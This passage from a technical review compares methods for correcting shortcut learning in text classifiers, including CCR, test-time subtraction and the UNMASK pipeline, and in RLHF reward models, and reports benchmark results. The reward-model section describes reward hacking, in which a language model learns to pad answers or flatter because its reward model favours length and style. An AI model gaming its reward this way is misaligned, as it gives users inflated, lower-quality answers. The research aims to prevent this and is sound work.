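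Balancing the groups also doesn't make the learned effect zero. In the invented film reviews at the start, a high score raised the chance of a positive label by 5 percentage points, whether the prose was favourable or unfavourable. If we reweight those 200 reviews so that all four combinations of score and label count equally, the positive share among reviews with favourable prose is 96% without a score and 83% with one. Among reviews with unfavourable prose, it is 24% without a score and 4% with one. A classifier fitted to these data would predict a lower chance of a positive label when a review includes "8/10". That gives the best predictions if the four groups really are equally common, but the effect has the wrong sign. Adding or removing the score in new texts would reveal the problem, but group accuracies alone might not.

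### Weighting features inside the network

Zhou and Zhu propose the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. CCR also retrains the last layer but needs no group labels for training. It first trains BERT with a penalty that discourages correlation among the numbers in its final representation (usually 128). It then freezes the encoder and sets each number to zero in turn, giving a high score to those whose removal makes the correct label less likely. The new last layer learns to rely on the high-scoring numbers.

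The score is meant to be a lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient for the label. The standard bound is

max[0, P(correct label with the feature) − P(correct label without it)]

The paper prints the probability of a wrong label in the second term. With that formula, a useless number can score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the correct label has a probability of 0.9 with or without it. This may be a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method should check the code. Even with the correct formula, the score measures a change in the network's own prediction, so if BERT relies on a shortcut, removing the shortcut will also make the correct label less likely in most texts.

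CCR's other component, inverse propensity weighting, may therefore be important. Within each class, it treats the examples the first classifier got wrong as the minority group and weights each group by the inverse of its share. If the classifier got 950 examples in a class right and 50 wrong, each wrong example counts 19 times as much as a right one.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Standard | JTT | GroupDRO | DFR | CCR |
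|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 75.2 |

CCR does well for a method without group labels, but its results come from a single random seed, and its lead on CivilComments is less than one percentage point. On Yelp reviews rewritten in the styles of Hemingway and Shakespeare, feature selection alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.8%. Making the features uncorrelated raised it to 86.6%, and the full method reached 88.7%.

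### Subtracting a word's effect at test time

Lu and colleagues correct a toxicity classifier's predictions after training. Their model has three branches. One processes the whole sentence, one processes only the words on a list of suspect terms, and one combines the two. At test time, they compute the full score and subtract the score that the listed words produce alone. If the full score is 2.0 and the listed words alone give 1.5, the final score is 0.5. A listed word can still affect the final score through the combined branch, which processes it in context.

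With RoBERTa, the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged fell from 8.4% to 2.9% among tweets with inoffensive identity words such as "gay". Among tweets with offensive identity words, the share fell from 81% to 71%, but this group had only 14 harmless tweets, judging by the published percentages. F1 hardly changed on ordinary tweets (91.7 to 91.9) and rose from 81.8 to 86.1 on the sentences written to fool classifiers.

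The method removes all of the word's direct influence, however much the word affects the label. A practitioner could instead scale the subtraction until the learned effect on counterfactual texts equals τ, although Lu and colleagues didn't try this. They warn that an incomplete word list could create new bias, and they didn't study dialect.

### UNMASK: finding the shortcuts automatically

These methods need groups, a word list or the mistakes of an earlier classifier, whereas UNMASK looks for the shortcuts itself. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o unlabelled examples and asked for superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program checks whether two sentences share more than half their words. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 programs, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

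The pipeline then tests on one part of the data whether each rule is associated with the labels, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on another part. It keeps the ten best rules. Next, it checks whether the classifier tends to predict the associated label even in texts where that label is wrong. Finally, GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real texts. The pipeline uses the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether the correct label is unchanged. A pattern counts as exploited if the edits lower the predicted probability of its label by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept their label. A full run on MNLI cost under $10.

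The rules that pass also define groups for debiasing. Last-layer retraining with these groups reached 71.8% on CivilComments, compared with 70.1% for Kirichenko and colleagues' version, which used hand-labelled groups. The rules recovered six of the eight identities in the dataset without using its demographic labels, missing only "male" and "female". When the groups came from a search for single words, followed by the same statistical tests, retraining reached 68.2%. Last-layer retraining did not help on HANS, where product of experts with inverse propensity weighting did best.

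Although UNMASK had found no exploited features in film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava debiased the IMDB classifier against eight of the patterns. Last-layer retraining barely changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%, but LEACE reduced it to 72.2%. The experiment used one seed, but the result is a good reason to debias only after finding a dependence.

UNMASK can't replace an estimate of the label effect because it accepts only edits that leave the label unchanged, so the right change in prediction is zero for every pair it uses. On CivilComments, the strongest pattern was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. This drop is a mistake when the rest of the comment is still toxic, but in other comments the insult is the only toxic part and the classifier should respond to it. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their rules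 can't express topic or style, and that removing several patterns at once can overstate the effect of each.

### Larger models and reward models

FEAG and AutoACER have been tried on natural text only with BERT and DistilBERT, the larger of which, BERT, has about 110 million parameters. Better pretraining doesn't reliably remove the need for correction. With standard training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT, but it was 3.3 points less accurate than BERT on the worst group in CivilComments.

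The audit also works on a large prompted model, since it needs only predictions. If the model gives no probabilities, one can count how many answers change. Someone who can't retrain the model could change the prompt or adjust the model's outputs, but there is no good evidence yet that either method can produce a chosen nonzero effect.

Researchers have done more work on reward models, whose scores developers use to train language models. If a reward model favours long answers, the language model learns to pad its answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance, which requires the reward to stay the same when only the length changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts to reduce sensitivity to length and flattery. On mathematical answers,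 its reward model gave nearly the same average reward at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. However, that test compares different answers, and longer ones may be better or worse for other reasons. Lengthening the same answer without adding content would be a more convincing test.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data. Answers that differ in a relevant quality keep their ranking. To teach the model to ignore style, the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The model can then still reward bullet points in a relevant answer but not in an irrelevant one, so the effect of style depends on context. A single average target can't capture this dependence.

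These methods either aim for an effect of zero or rank answers without specifying an effect's size. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to using an estimate. In its simulation, length has no effect on preference, but ordinary regression gives it a weight of about 0.53 because the measure of content is noisy. A causal method gives length a weight of about zero, but it removes the influence of length from both content and preference, so it estimates a weight only for content. The zero seems to come from leaving length out of the reward, so the simulation doesn't show that such an estimate could serve as a target.

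Zero isn't always the right target effect for a reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between answers, refusals of requests for personal information had 161 times the odds of being the preferred answer. Refusing may well be the correct response to such requests. They didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so the result describes only the data.

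### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A word matters but the classifier overweights it, and clean edits are possible | Match the estimated effect | Learned effect, separately for clear and ambiguous texts |
| A feature must not influence the prediction | Zero-target penalty on single texts | Spread of the changes, using edits from another method |
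| Every training text has a group label | GroupDRO with early stopping | Worst-group accuracy, with counts |
| Only a small set has group labels | Last-layer retraining, or JTT if that fails | Sign of the learned effect, and stability across seeds |
| Nobody knows what the shortcut is | UNMASK's search | Whether each pattern should count in some texts |
| Listed words cause false alarms in toxicity detection | Subtraction at test time | Missed toxic comments |
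| A reward model favours length or style | Tie labels or an invariance penalty | Reward for a padded copy of the same answer |
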